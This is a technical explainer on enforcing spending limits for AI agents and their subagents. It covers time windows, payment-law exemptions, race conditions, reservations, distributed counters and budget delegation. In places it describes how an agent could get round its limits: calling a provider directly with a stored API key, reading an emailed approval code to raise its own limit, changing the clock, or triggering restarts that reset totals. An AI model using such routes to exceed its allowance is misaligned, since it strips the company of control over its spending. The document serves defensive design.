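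### When no provider sees everything

Suppose the company gives its agent a payment card, a stablecoin wallet and an account with an online marketplace, each with a $2,000 daily limit for the company as a whole. All three providers are right to count the whole company's spending together, but the agent can still spend $6,000 a day. No provider can detect the excess because each sees only its own total.

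A gateway solves part of this problem. In Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a rule that doesn't split by provider adds up the cost of requests to every model provider behind the gateway. The rule can't count requests sent directly to a provider, so an agent with a provider's API key in its files can bypass the gateway without exceeding any limit set on the gateway.

For purchases, only the company can see all the spending. It can keep the card details and wallet keys in one service that checks the company's total before every payment, and give the agents access only to that service. The providers' limits then serve as a backup. If the company set them at $1,200 for the card and $400 each for the wallet and the marketplace, spending across the three could not exceed $2,000 even if the company's check failed.

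## Choosing the period a limit covers

A company that keeps one running total for all its agents still has to decide how long each purchase counts toward it. With a fixed window, such as a calendar day, the total returns to zero at a set time. With a rolling window of 24 hours, each purchase stops counting a day after it was made. A token bucket is an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum. A lifetime limit never resets, and a per-task limit lasts as long as one task.

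### The most each limit allows

All of these can be set to $2,000, but they allow different amounts. In the table, L is the limit, W is the length of the window and t is the length of the period in question. For the token bucket, b is its capacity and r is its refill rate. The brackets in ⌈t/W⌉ mean that t/W is rounded up to a whole number.

| Limit | Most in any period of length t | In a few minutes | In 24 hours | In 30 days |
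|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per calendar day | L × (⌈t/W⌉ + 1) | $4,000 | $4,000 | $62,000 |
| $2,000 per rolling 24 hours | L × ⌈t/W⌉ | $2,000 | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Token bucket that holds $2,000 and refills $2,000 a day | b + rt | Just over $2,000 | $4,000 | $62,000 |
| $2,000 for the agent's lifetime | L | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

A calendar-day limit can let agents spend twice the daily amount within minutes, because the allowance resets at midnight. If each of the company's four subagents spends $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01, they spend $4,000 in two minutes, and neither day's total exceeds $2,000. The reset can also come during the day, as Stripe's does in California, where midnight UTC is 4 or 5 p.m. Calendar days are still popular because they match the company's accounts and everyone knows when the allowance returns. The business day in the US cash rule is also a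 fixed window.

A rolling window removes the midnight problem, but the software has to store the time and price of every purchase in the past 24 hours. A version that needs less storage keeps only hourly totals and adds the current hour's total to those of the previous 24. It sometimes counts a purchase for almost an hour too long, but it never allows more than $2,000 in 24 hours.

To run a token bucket, the software stores only two numbers, the amount in the bucket and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, the software adds the refill since that time, discards anything above the maximum, and allows the purchase if the bucket holds enough to pay for it. Network engineers use the same method to control traffic. According to the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a sender usually uses one token per packet, but a common variation uses one token per byte to account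 for packet size. A spending limit needs the second version, with dollars in place of bytes.

The three windows also affect honest work differently. Suppose the subagents spend the full $2,000 at 3 p.m. on Monday and need to buy something at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Under the calendar-day limit, they have $2,000 available. Under the rolling limit, they have nothing until 3 p.m. Under the token bucket, they have $1,500, because it has been refilling since Monday's purchase.

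To keep spending within $2,000 in any 24 hours, a builder using the bucket can choose b and r so that b plus one day's refill comes to $2,000. For example, the bucket could hold $500 and refill at $1,500 a day. After a $500 purchase, the agent would then have to wait eight hours to make another of that size. The drawback is a lower long-run allowance, at most $45,500 in 30 days. The bucket should hold at least the per-purchase cap, or the largest permitted purchases could never go through.

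A lifetime limit gives the firmest bound, but it eventually stops an agent that does useful work every day. A per-task limit suits such an agent better, as long as the agent can't create tasks. If each of n tasks has a limit of L, the total is bounded by n × L. Giving each task's allowance an expiry date also helps, because otherwise an agent could spend the rest of an old allowance months after people had forgotten about the task.

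### Several periods at once

The daily limits do little to stop spending that builds up slowly. An agent that spends $1,900 a day stays under the $2,000 limit but spends $57,000 in 30 days. If the company expects to spend no more than $20,000 a month, it needs a monthly limit as well. It still needs the daily limit, because without it the four subagents could spend the whole $20,000 in 20 minutes. Using both gives people time to notice a fault and caps the month's loss at $20,000 if nobody does.

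Circle lets customers cap an agent wallet's spending per transaction, day, week and month, using rolling windows for the three time limits. Its documentation gives example caps of 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 USDC, a dollar stablecoin. An agent spending as fast as these caps allow would reach the weekly cap on the fourth day and have to wait until the eighth to spend more. It would reach the weekly cap again on the eleventh day and the monthly cap on the sixteenth.

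Circle requires each cap to be no larger than the next. This prevents contradictory settings, such as a daily cap above the weekly one, but not useless ones. With a daily cap of 500, a weekly cap of 3,500 or more would never block anything. A customer could also set all four caps to 5,000, and a single transfer could then use up the month's allowance. The caps don't work on the test network, so developers can't test them before using wallets that hold real money.

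Cobo's wallet for AI agents has rolling windows of 1 hour, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days. Each can limit the dollar value, the amount of a token or the number of transactions, and a payment must pass every limit that applies. When the software refuses a payment, it returns the amount the agent has already spent and the time when the window will have room again. An agent can use this information to wait, but it can also use it to reduce the order to an amount that still fits, much as some customer-service agents paid $500 when a customer had asked for $1,200.

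Cobo's dollar limits also depend on a market price for each token. If that price is unavailable, the software skips the dollar limit and lets the payment proceed. A customer can also set a second limit in units of the token itself, which works without a price.

### European limits that only the payer can renew

Every time-based limit renews if the agent waits, but European payment law includes a limit that doesn't renew with time. Banks and other payment providers must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a card and PIN. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets them skip it for small payments, to keep those payments convenient. The thresholds are lower for remote purchases, such as those online, because the payer isn't physically present.

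Each exemption caps the single payment and also limits the payments made since the last strong authentication. The table gives the UK figures alongside the EU figures, which come from EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of its laws.

| Type of payment | Single payment | Total since last authentication | Number since last authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU contactless, Article 11 | €50 | €150 | 5 |
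| EU remote, Article 16 | €30 | €100 | 5 |
| UK contactless, until 18 March 2026 | £100 | £300 | 5 |
| UK contactless, from 19 March 2026 | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | No fixed figure |
| UK remote | £25 | £85 | 5 |

According to the European Banking Authority's answer *Contactless payments at point of sale*, a provider need not apply both the total and the count, but can choose one at the outset and use it consistently. Under the count, a thief with a stolen card could make five €50 payments without a PIN, for €250. Under the total, the cardholder could buy seventy-five €2 coffees without a PIN, instead of the five the count allows.

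Neither limit resets with time. Vivid Money's *What are the limits for contactless payments?* gives the example of a customer who makes seven contactless purchases of €20 in January. An eighth in February would bring the total to €160, above the €150 limit, so Vivid declines it. If the limit were €150 a day, a thief with the card could spend that much every day.

Vivid adds the new payment before comparing the total with the limit. The regulation refers to the amount of "previous" payments, so on a literal reading a card with exactly €150 on its counter could make one more payment of €50. An agent's limit should work the way Vivid's does, because a check that leaves out the new purchase can let the total exceed the limit by the full per-purchase cap.

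In a second answer with the same title, the EBA explains that the contactless counter resets at the next in-person payment with strong authentication, in a shop or at a cash machine. Authenticating an online purchase doesn't reset it.

A physical card and its digital version on a phone have separate counters, even if both draw on one account, according to the EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption*. This multiplies the allowance, as any narrow key does, but the question the EBA was answering gives a good reason for separate counters. If one counter covered every device and any authentication reset it, an owner who hadn't noticed the loss of a card would keep renewing the thief's allowance by using their phone.

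A company's agents could have the same problem. Suppose one subagent keeps reordering the $400 chair while another asks a manager to approve a desk. If the approval resets the total they share, it also lets the faulty subagent spend another $2,000 on chairs. The company can instead have the approval cover only the desk, without resetting the shared total.

### Changes in the United Kingdom and the EU

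The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, removed all three fixed figures for contactless payments from 19 March 2026 through its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). A provider may now skip strong authentication for any contactless payment that it identifies as low risk. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* encouraged providers to let customers choose their own limits. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reported that banks were not changing their policies immediately. The fixed figures for remote payments remain in the FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021).

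The UK's contactless rule is a poor model for a company that wants to limit its agents' spending. A risk test sets no maximum on a series of payments that each look low risk, though it may stop more fraud than a counter and interrupt fewer honest customers. An agent that buys online makes remote payments, so the UK's rule for remote payments, which has not changed, is the closer comparison.

In the EU, the 2018 limits still apply, but they are due to be replaced. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled a vote on the new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December 2026. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. An April compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives the EBA one year from entry into force to draft new exemptions. These could depend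 on fraud risk, the amount, how often a payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. The law firm A&L Goodbody notes that consumers and businesses could therefore have different thresholds.

### Accidental resets

A limit can also reset by accident. If the software keeps the running total in a session's memory, the total disappears when the session ends or crashes. Many operators restart crashed programs automatically, so if the purchasing agent crashes whenever the limit blocks a purchase, each restart sets the total back to zero. The four subagents can spend $2,000 every two minutes, so with quick restarts they could spend close to $60,000 an hour under a limit of $2,000 a day.

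The software should therefore store the total outside the session, in a place the agent can't edit. If the software can't read the total after a restart, it should refuse purchases until it can, rather than assume the total is zero. Storing the total outside the session also lets several sessions share it, though simultaneous purchases then need extra care.

Routine changes can have the same effect as a crash. A manager who raises the daily limit from $2,000 to $2,500 at noon probably means to allow another $500 that day. If the software restarts the count from zero when the limit changes, the agents can spend up to $4,500. The count can also restart from zero when a card or wallet is replaced. And if the software takes the date from a computer that the agent controls, the agent can get a new day's limit by changing the clock.

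### Who may reset a counter

Sometimes a person has good reason to reset a total early, for example when the company is furnishing a new office. The reset should require something the agent can't supply, because otherwise the agent can grant itself a new allowance. A PIN protects a stolen card because the thief doesn't know it, so it won't stop an agent whose user has typed the PIN into the conversation to save time.

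To change a spending policy in Circle's wallet, the customer must enter a one-time code that Circle emails to the address linked to the agent's session. If the agent manages that mailbox, it can request a higher limit, read the code and confirm the change. An attacker who takes control of the agent could do the same. The codes should go to a mailbox that the agent can't open. A physical security key that someone has to touch is safer still, as long as the person checks what they are approving.

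Cobo fixes a wallet's limits once the customer activates the agreement that contains them, which Cobo calls a pact. The agent then can't persuade anyone to raise a limit halfway through a job. This protection depends on control over new pacts, so the agent must not be able to activate one itself. The EU's April text would similarly require strong authentication when a payer remotely raises a spending limit on their own account.

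Even a reset that only a manager can perform weakens the limit if the manager approves every request. Three resets in a day raise a $2,000 daily limit to $8,000. The software can show the manager what the agents have bought since the last reset, which makes thirty identical chairs easy to notice. It should also keep the totals for longer periods unchanged when the daily total is reset. If the company has a $20,000 limit for any 30 days, resetting the daily total lets the agents spend that money sooner but doesn't let them spend more.

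## Keeping the total correct when sessions run in parallel

Even when all sessions share one running total, simultaneous purchases can pass the limit check before the software records any of them. Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on the timing of the requests.

### How four subagents overspend together

Suppose the company's agents have spent $1,700 of the day's $2,000 limit, and each of the four subagents wants a $250 desk. For each request, the software reads the total, checks that the price fits, places the order and then records the purchase.

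| Time | What happens | Stored total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The software reads the total for all four requests and finds $300 remaining | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| 10:00:01 | It compares each $250 price with $300 and allows all four | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| 10:00:30 | The sellers accept the four orders | $1,700 | $2,700 |
| 10:00:31 | The software records the four purchases | $2,700 | $2,700 |

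Together the purchases exceed the limit by $700, although each would have fit on its own. This race is more likely with agents than in most software, because an order on a slow website can take half a minute, and any request that arrives during that time is checked against the old total.

The recorded total can also be wrong. If the software calculates $1,700 + $250 for each purchase and stores the result, it writes $1,950 four times. The stored total is then $750 too low, and the software will allow another $50 of spending. Database engineers call this a lost update. Adding $250 to whatever total is stored at that moment corrects the record, but it doesn't stop the company from buying all four desks.

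### Reserving the money first

To prevent the race, the software has to check the total and add the new charge in one atomic step, meaning one that no other request can interrupt. The added amount is a reservation, because the purchase has not happened yet.

1. The first subagent asks for $250. The counter finds that $1,700 + $250 = $1,950, which is within the limit, and stores $1,950.
2. The second subagent asks for $250. The counter finds that $1,950 + $250 = $2,200, refuses the request and leaves the total at $1,950.
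3. The third and fourth subagents ask for $250 each and get the same refusal.
4. The first subagent orders its desk.

The requests may arrive in any order, but only one can succeed. Many databases can enforce this with a single instruction that adds $250 only if the new total is at most $2,000 and reports whether it did.

The company could instead lock the total until each purchase is complete. That is also safe, but the other subagents would have to wait for a slow website even when $1,000 remained, enough for all four desks.

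*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) proposed reservations to avoid such waits in databases. A transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, first sets aside the quantity it may need. The database then takes back the unused part if the transaction succeeds, or the whole quantity if it fails.

In O'Neil's example, a warehouse has 100 units in stock. The database tracks the minimum and maximum stock that could result from the transactions still open. One transaction sets aside 50 units, so the minimum falls to 50. A second transaction requests another 50 units on condition that at least 20 remain, and the database rejects the request. The second transaction then requests 20 units on condition that at least 30 remain, which succeeds and lowers the minimum to 30. A third transaction would return 30 units. This raises the maximum to 130 but leaves the minimum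 at 30, because the return may never happen.

A spending limit needs the same caution, so the software should count every open purchase as if it will go through.

### Settling the true cost

With reservations, the software first reserves the most a purchase could cost, then places the order, and finally settles by replacing the reservation with the true cost. If a desk costs $220 and delivery could add up to $30, the software reserves $250. If the final bill is $232, it returns $18 to the limit.

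The order itself should carry the same maximum, for example through a card authorisation capped at $250. If a seller charges $270 anyway, the software should record $270, even if that takes the total past the limit. Recording only $250 would understate the total and let the next purchase add to the overspend.

A crash between the stages leaves a reservation with no result. In O'Neil's method, the database cancels that reservation unless the transaction requested that it survive a crash. A payment's reservation needs to survive, because the seller may already have the money. But if every reservation lasted until someone settled it, a subagent that crashed before ordering anything would tie up $250 indefinitely.

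The software can tell these cases apart by marking each reservation "reserved" at first and "sent" just before contacting the seller. It can release a reservation that has stayed at "reserved" for ten minutes. If the reservation is marked "sent", the software has to find out from the seller or the bank what happened. The change from "reserved" to "sent" must also be atomic. Otherwise a slow subagent could place its order just after the software had released its money to another subagent.

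### Retrying without buying twice

An idempotency key is a unique label on an order that makes it safe to resend the order if its confirmation gets lost. A seller that supports these keys responds to a repeated key with the result of the first order instead of creating another. The counter should use the same key, so that a retry reuses the existing reservation instead of adding a second one.

The key has to stay the same for every attempt at one purchase. Agents make this harder because a subagent that reorders the $400 chair makes a new tool call, and software that creates a key for each tool call would treat the repeat as a new order. The software can instead build the key from the approved purchase request, giving a key such as "request 118, chair 1". If the company wants two chairs, the second has the key "request 118, chair 2", so the software accepts it as a separate order.

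### The overshoot when costs are recorded afterwards

Some systems check the total before an action but add the action's cost only after it finishes. Cloudflare's AI Gateway works this way, and Cloudflare warns that a burst of concurrent requests can briefly exceed a limit.

The overshoot still has a bound. Let L be the limit and c the most that one action can cost. Let n be the largest number of actions in flight, meaning actions that the software has allowed but whose cost it has not yet recorded. Suppose it allows a new action whenever the recorded total is below L. When it allows the last one, the only spending missing from the record belongs to the actions in flight, including the new one. They cost at most n × c together, so

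overshoot < n × c

If the check also adds the new action's own price, as it did for the four desks, that price already fits within the limit, so the bound falls to (n − 1) × c. For four $250 purchases, the bound is $750, just above the actual $700.

A per-action limit helps here because it sets c. With a cap of $500 and four purchases under way at once, the overshoot stays below $2,000. Limiting the number of subagents limits n, but only if the software records costs promptly. If records arrive ten minutes late and each of four subagents can make five purchases in that time, n is 20 and the bound is $10,000.

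For cheap actions, the bound may be small enough to accept. If 50 model calls are running at once and each costs at most 20 cents, the overshoot stays below $10. The company could set the limit at $1,990 and be sure of spending less than $2,000.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured the case where n is 1, using a single agent caught in a loop of retries with a cap of about half a cent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, two tools that recorded costs after each call both let the agent spend 168 per cent of the cap, because they allowed the call that crossed it. A limit of five iterations in CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, let it spend almost 14 times the cap, because an iteration has no fixed price.

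### Overruns that users reported

Khan also collected public reports of agents overspending on language models. Khan started with popular open-source agent projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and users report faults. A project qualified if it offered a budget or token limit, or if a fault report's title mentioned a cost overrun. Khan searched the reports of 21 projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

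The resulting catalogue has 110 entries, of which 63 are confirmed overruns. The rest are 28 gaps that project maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a missing budget feature and five borderline cases. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 on Claude Code in four days.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in projects that different people built independently. As Khan acknowledges, we can't tell from it how common they are, because the search selected projects and reports that mentioned cost problems. It also doesn't include a count of runs that went well. Khan then examined 20 popular projects chosen without those search terms and found possible cases in 12. This is some evidence that the search terms didn't create the pattern, but only one person classified those cases, relying on just a title and a first comment for more than half of them.

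The evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence that overruns happen. Two people classified the entries independently, and Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Their agreement was 0.84 on the type of report but only 0.44, a moderate level, on which of eight causes was responsible. The section that gives the 0.44 later contradicts this by stating that only one person assigned the causes.

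Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. Eleven entries involve delegation to several agents, which is where Khan places the race. The raters found it hard to separate these two groups, so neither count is a reliable guide to how many overruns come from races.

### Three agents with one small budget

To reproduce the race, Khan had three subagents call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, so three calls cost 69 units. The unsafe version checked a shared budget of 60 units before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. It overspent in all 30 runs.

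Three versions that set budget aside before spending it never overspent. Two of them, one written in Python and the other in Rust, kept a shared counter with a lock and reserved 31 units before each call. The third divided the budget equally among the subagents in advance, and Khan ran it with two different budgets.

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed, out of 3 | Average spending | Runs over budget |
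|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: check first, record later | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with reservations (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with reservations (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 runs are close to one run repeated, because Khan used settings that make the model's output almost identical each time. They show how the race works but can't be used to estimate how often it would happen in practice. The unsafe version overspent only when the budget was below 69, so a developer who tested it with a budget of 100 would have seen no overspending.

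The Rust version with a shared counter is also a weak test of overspending. Its shorter prompt used one unit per call, so even three unguarded calls would have stayed far below 60. Its refusals do show that the reservations worked.

With a budget of 60 units, dividing it in advance kept the total within the limit but blocked every call. Each subagent got 20 units and needed to reserve 31, although the full budget would have covered two calls. The shared counters allowed one call and refused the others. In the Python version, that call left 37 units after settlement, enough to reserve a second. Software that makes refused requests wait for open reservations to settle can therefore make more calls within the same limit.

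Rust's compiler rejects code that copies a budget or reuses it after handing it over. Khan translated the unsafe pattern into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. This protects against a programmer forgetting the lock, but it doesn't make the limit tighter. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did just as well. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust.

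### What cautious estimates cost

Unlike the price of a purchase, the cost of a model call isn't known in advance, because it depends partly on the length of the answer. Khan's software therefore reserves enough for a high estimate of the input plus the longest answer the request permits. Over 5,190 calls, the default method reserved 6.2 times the true cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. An adaptive method lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the input exactly brought the reservation close to the true cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

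High reservations matter most when many calls run at once. Suppose the company allows $50 a day for model calls that cost 10 cents each, and the software reserves 60 cents for each. A hundred simultaneous calls would cost only $10 but need $60 of reservations, so the software can admit only 83 at first.

Some of the limit may also remain unspent. In a trial with Rig, a Rust toolkit for agents, Khan set a cap of 5 cents. The software completed 22 of 40 tasks for about 4 cents and refused the other 18. At the average cost per task, the remaining cent would have paid for about five more.

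Even these reservations fail if the bill can exceed the estimate. According to Khan, this happens with reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Providers charge for that text, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the maximum answer length does not limit it. A builder should check what each provider's maximum covers and set a separate reasoning limit where the provider offers one. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to the amount the software needs to reserve per call.

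Settlement also depends on the provider, because the software uses the provider's reported usage to work out how much money to return to the limit. Four reports about one project in the catalogue describe missing or incorrect usage figures. Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their caps, by an average of 14 per cent. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138 per cent. Comparing the record with the true bill after every three calls cut the average overshoot to 23 per cent, but 593 sessions still exceeded their caps.

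### One counter or several

Khan's Rust budget works inside one running program. The paper outlines a reservation service for several machines but does not test it. The simplest version is a single counter that every session contacts before it acts. Contacting the counter won't hold up an agent that takes half a minute to place an order, but it may hold up a service that checks thousands of requests a second across several continents. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, put the delay from coordinating distant data centres at up to hundreds of milliseconds.

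They avoid most of that delay by dividing the allowance among several copies of the counter. In their example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, which leaves 30 units to spend. Three copies in different places get 10 units each. A copy with enough units can approve a request immediately, without contacting the others. A copy with too few must refuse the request or get units from another copy.

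This design can't exceed the limit, because only the copy that holds a unit can spend it or give it away. A copy's records may not yet include units on their way to it, but that can only make it refuse spending the limit would allow. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) points out that copies that accept every change and combine the results later don't guarantee the limit will hold. When Balegas and colleagues tested their design on Riak, a distributed database, it kept to the limit without the delay of coordinating every change.

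The drawback is that one subagent can run short while others hold allowance they aren't using. If the company gives each of four subagents $500 and each spends $425, the remaining $300 is split into four parts of $75. No subagent can buy a $250 desk until the others hand over their shares, although a single counter would have allowed the purchase.

A subagent that crashes permanently also leaves the unspent part of its share unusable. The company can recover that money by making each share a lease that expires at a set time. The subagent must stop ordering before then, and any order it has already sent still counts against its share. The company should wait a little past the deadline before reassigning the rest, in case the subagent's clock is slow.

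Approximate sharing avoids both problems by giving up the firm limit. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes a provider with ten hosting centres that wants to hold one customer's traffic to 100 megabits per second. Applying the full limit at each centre allows 1,000 megabits per second in total. Giving each centre 10 megabits per second wastes capacity unless traffic is spread evenly.

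Each limiter measures its local traffic several times a second, sends the figure to a few others chosen at random, and then estimates the total. In one design, if the estimate is 125 megabits against a limit of 100, every limiter drops a fifth of its traffic. Another design divides the limit among the centres according to how many connections are competing for it at each one.

Raghavan and colleagues tested three designs with two limiters sharing 10 megabits. All three kept to the limit over one-second periods, but two let through bursts over tenths of a second. The design based on connections also held closely to a 50-megabit limit with as many as 490 limiters. But information about a surge takes time to reach the other limiters, so no such system can be perfectly accurate and respond immediately.

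Network traffic tolerates these errors because a sender can resend dropped data and a brief burst does little harm. Approximate sharing therefore suits a website that limits agents' page requests, especially where a central limiter is infeasible or too slow, as Torre, Chang and Wang put it in *Distributed Rate Limiter*. It is less suitable for purchases, because a burst of them leaves the company with desks it did not want.

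| Method | Overshoot | Delay | Unused allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter with reservations | None if no cost exceeds its reservation | A message to the counter before every action | Money held by open reservations |
| Local leases | None if no cost exceeds its reservation | None until a share runs out, then a transfer | Money in the shares of idle or crashed agents |
| Approximate sharing | Brief bursts until the limiters exchange new figures | None | A little when the estimates are too high |

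A central counter is the best choice for the company's four subagents. Purchases are few and slow, so the extra message adds almost no overhead, and any subagent that needs the remaining money can use all of it.

### When the counter is unreachable

The builder has to decide in advance whether the software refuses or allows purchases when the central counter fails. For payments, it should refuse. If it allows them, a ten-minute outage lets the four subagents make 20 purchases, worth up to $10,000, and an agent or attacker that can overload the counter could cause such an outage deliberately.

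Leases can keep urgent work going while the counter is down. The company could give each subagent $100 to use only during an outage and count all $400 toward the day's total in advance. The subagents could then buy small items, and the total would still stay within $2,000. If the company left the $400 out of the total, the real limit would be $2,400.

When the counter fails, it is usually better to keep allowing actions that are cheap and do no lasting harm, such as searching a public catalogue. A few hundred extra searches are a smaller problem than stopping every agent until someone repairs the counter.

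## Passing a limit down to subagents

So far the four subagents have drawn on one counter kept for the whole company. Suppose the company instead gives the day's $2,000 to the main agent, which decides how much each subagent may spend. The agents together then stay within $2,000 only if the main agent subtracts whatever it passes on from its own allowance.

### The conservation rule

Let L be the limit an agent receives, S what it has spent itself, H what it still holds, and G₁ to Gₙ the amounts it has given to its n subagents. The conservation rule is

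S + H + G₁ + … + Gₙ ≤ L, with no amount below zero

If every subagent follows the same rule with the amount it received, the main agent and all its subagents together stay within L. A subagent with no subagents of its own can spend at most the amount it received. Its parent and the parent's subagents together can therefore spend at most S + H + G₁ + … + Gₙ, which is no more than the parent's limit. The same argument applies at each level up to the main agent.

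It is easy to forget that the main agent's own spending also counts toward the $2,000 limit. If it gives each of the four subagents $500, it has nothing left to spend. Software that checks only whether the four shares fit within $2,000 would approve this and then let the main agent spend another $400, for a total of $2,400. To have money of its own, the main agent could keep $400 and give each subagent $400.

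### Copying, dividing and charging ancestors

In the simplest design, the software starts each subagent with its parent's settings, including the limit. The main agent and its four subagents then have $2,000 each, or $10,000 in total. If each subagent starts four more, there are 21 agents with $42,000 between them.

Dividing the limit into five shares of $400 keeps the total at $2,000. But a subagent that needs a $450 desk can't buy it, although the desk is under the $500 cap and the other four agents hold $1,600 they may never use. The main agent can move $50 of its own share to the subagent, leaving itself $350, but only if it knows the subagent is short and still has $50 to move. Dividing also works badly when the main agent doesn't know how many subagents it will start. If it plans for 20 and starts four, each has $100 and most of the money goes unused.

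In the third design, the main agent keeps the money and each subagent gets a spending limit. Each purchase counts toward the subagent's own total and the totals of all its ancestors (its parent, its parent's parent and so on), and every one of those totals has to stay within its limit.

Suppose each subagent has a ceiling of $800. Three of them spend $600 each, which brings the main agent's total to $1,800. The fourth asks to buy a $450 desk. Its own total would be $450, but the main agent's would reach $2,250, so the software refuses. The four ceilings add up to $3,200 without breaking the conservation rule, because a ceiling doesn't give a subagent any money. As with a single counter, the software has to check and update all the totals in one atomic step.

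A shared pool is the same design without the ceilings. The table compares all four for the main agent and its four subagents.

| Design | Most the five agents can spend | A subagent's $450 desk | Chairs bought by a subagent that keeps reordering one for $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy $2,000 to each subagent | $10,000 | Allowed | 5 |
| Divide into five shares of $400 | $2,000 | Refused | 1 |
| Shared pool of $2,000 | $2,000 | Allowed if the pool has $450 | Up to 5, which empties the pool |
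| Charge all ancestors, with a ceiling of $800 per subagent | $2,000 | Allowed if the main agent's total has room | 2 |

For the company, charging ancestors is the best of the four because it lets the subagent buy its desk and stops the faulty one after two chairs. The drawback is that the software that keeps the main agent's total has to check every purchase before it goes through.

Only a divided limit lets subagents keep buying when they can't reach that software. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Suppose one payment remains and two subagents have lost contact with each other. Neither can tell whether the other has already used the payment, so if both are allowed to use it, they may pay twice. A cut-off subagent can pay safely only if the payment was assigned to it alone beforehand.

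### Returning what a subagent did not spend

Less of a divided limit goes unused if subagents return what they have left when they finish. A subagent that spent $280 of its $400 can return $120 to the main agent, which can pass it to the subagent trying to buy the desk. Before moving the money, the software has to block further spending by the first subagent. It also has to ignore duplicates of the return message.

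It also has to wait for purchases whose outcome is unknown. Zhu and Wang describe a main agent that is allowed to make two payments and lets workers A and B make one each.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The software waits, decides that A has crashed and returns A's payment to the main agent.
4. The main agent passes it to B, which pays again.
5. A's original payment goes through.

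The agents have now made three payments under a limit of two, although their shares never added up to more than two. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because a lost request and a slow one look the same from outside.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep the amount charged until the gateway, the software that carries out payments, confirms either that the payment succeeded or that it didn't happen and the gateway will reject the old request if it arrives later. If neither confirmation ever comes, the amount stays charged permanently. The main agent may then lose the use of money it never spent, but it can't spend the same money twice.

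Restarting a subagent shouldn't give it a new share of the limit, just as it shouldn't reset a running total. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a design for limiting how many tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) agents consume, records each grant under the task's identity, so a restarted or renamed agent gets no new grant for the same task. Unused tokens return to the common pool only after the host software has verified the result or settled the account.

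A subagent can also work for two parents. Suppose two subagents ask the same reviewer to check an order, and each passes on a reference to the same $100. The reviewer has $100 to spend, not $200. Zhu and Wang let an agent combine two amounts only if they came from separate parts of the original limit. Under ancestor charging, the software has to charge the main agent only once for what the reviewer spends, even though two paths lead from the reviewer to the main agent.

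### Permissions that can only get narrower

Many agent systems pass permissions down in signed digital credentials called tokens. One influential kind is the macaroon, introduced by Birgisson and colleagues in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can use it, subject to conditions called caveats, such as "office furniture only" or "expires at 5 p.m." According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), caveats can restrict the holder's authority but never expand it.

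A holder can add a caveat without contacting the issuer, because the new signature is calculated from the old one and the caveat. Reversing this calculation is practically impossible, so nobody further down the chain can remove a caveat. A main agent can therefore give a subagent a narrower macaroon immediately, even offline. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system for delegating permissions among agents, uses macaroons to avoid asking a central identity service for a new credential at every handover.

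Narrowing guarantees that each subagent's limit is no larger than its parent's, or Gᵢ ≤ L for every i. Conservation is a stronger condition, which requires the shares to add up to no more than L. Suppose the main agent holds a macaroon for $2,000 of purchases and gives each of four subagents a copy narrowed to $1,000. Every copy is valid, but together they allow $4,000, and the main agent still has its original. Narrowing the copies to $400 wouldn't guarantee conservation either, because the main agent could make any number of them.

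Even one holder can exceed a total written in a macaroon, because the macaroon doesn't change when the holder spends money. A seller that checks only the signature and caveats would accept a sixth $400 purchase just as it accepted the first. Caveats alone can enforce a per-action limit, but a limit on the total also needs a shared record of past spending that every seller or payment service checks. All copies of a macaroon have the same identifier as the original, so a payment service can add every copy's purchases to one running total under that identifier.

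*AgentCap* (2026) uses tokens that carry a budget of calls, and a child's budget can't be larger than its parent's. The child must also be allowed fewer further handovers than its parent, which limits the length of a chain of subagents but not the number of subagents one parent can have. These rules alone would let a parent with 100 calls give 100 to each of four children. AgentCap's gateway also checks the remaining budget before each call, but the total stays within 100 only if all four children draw on the same remaining budget.

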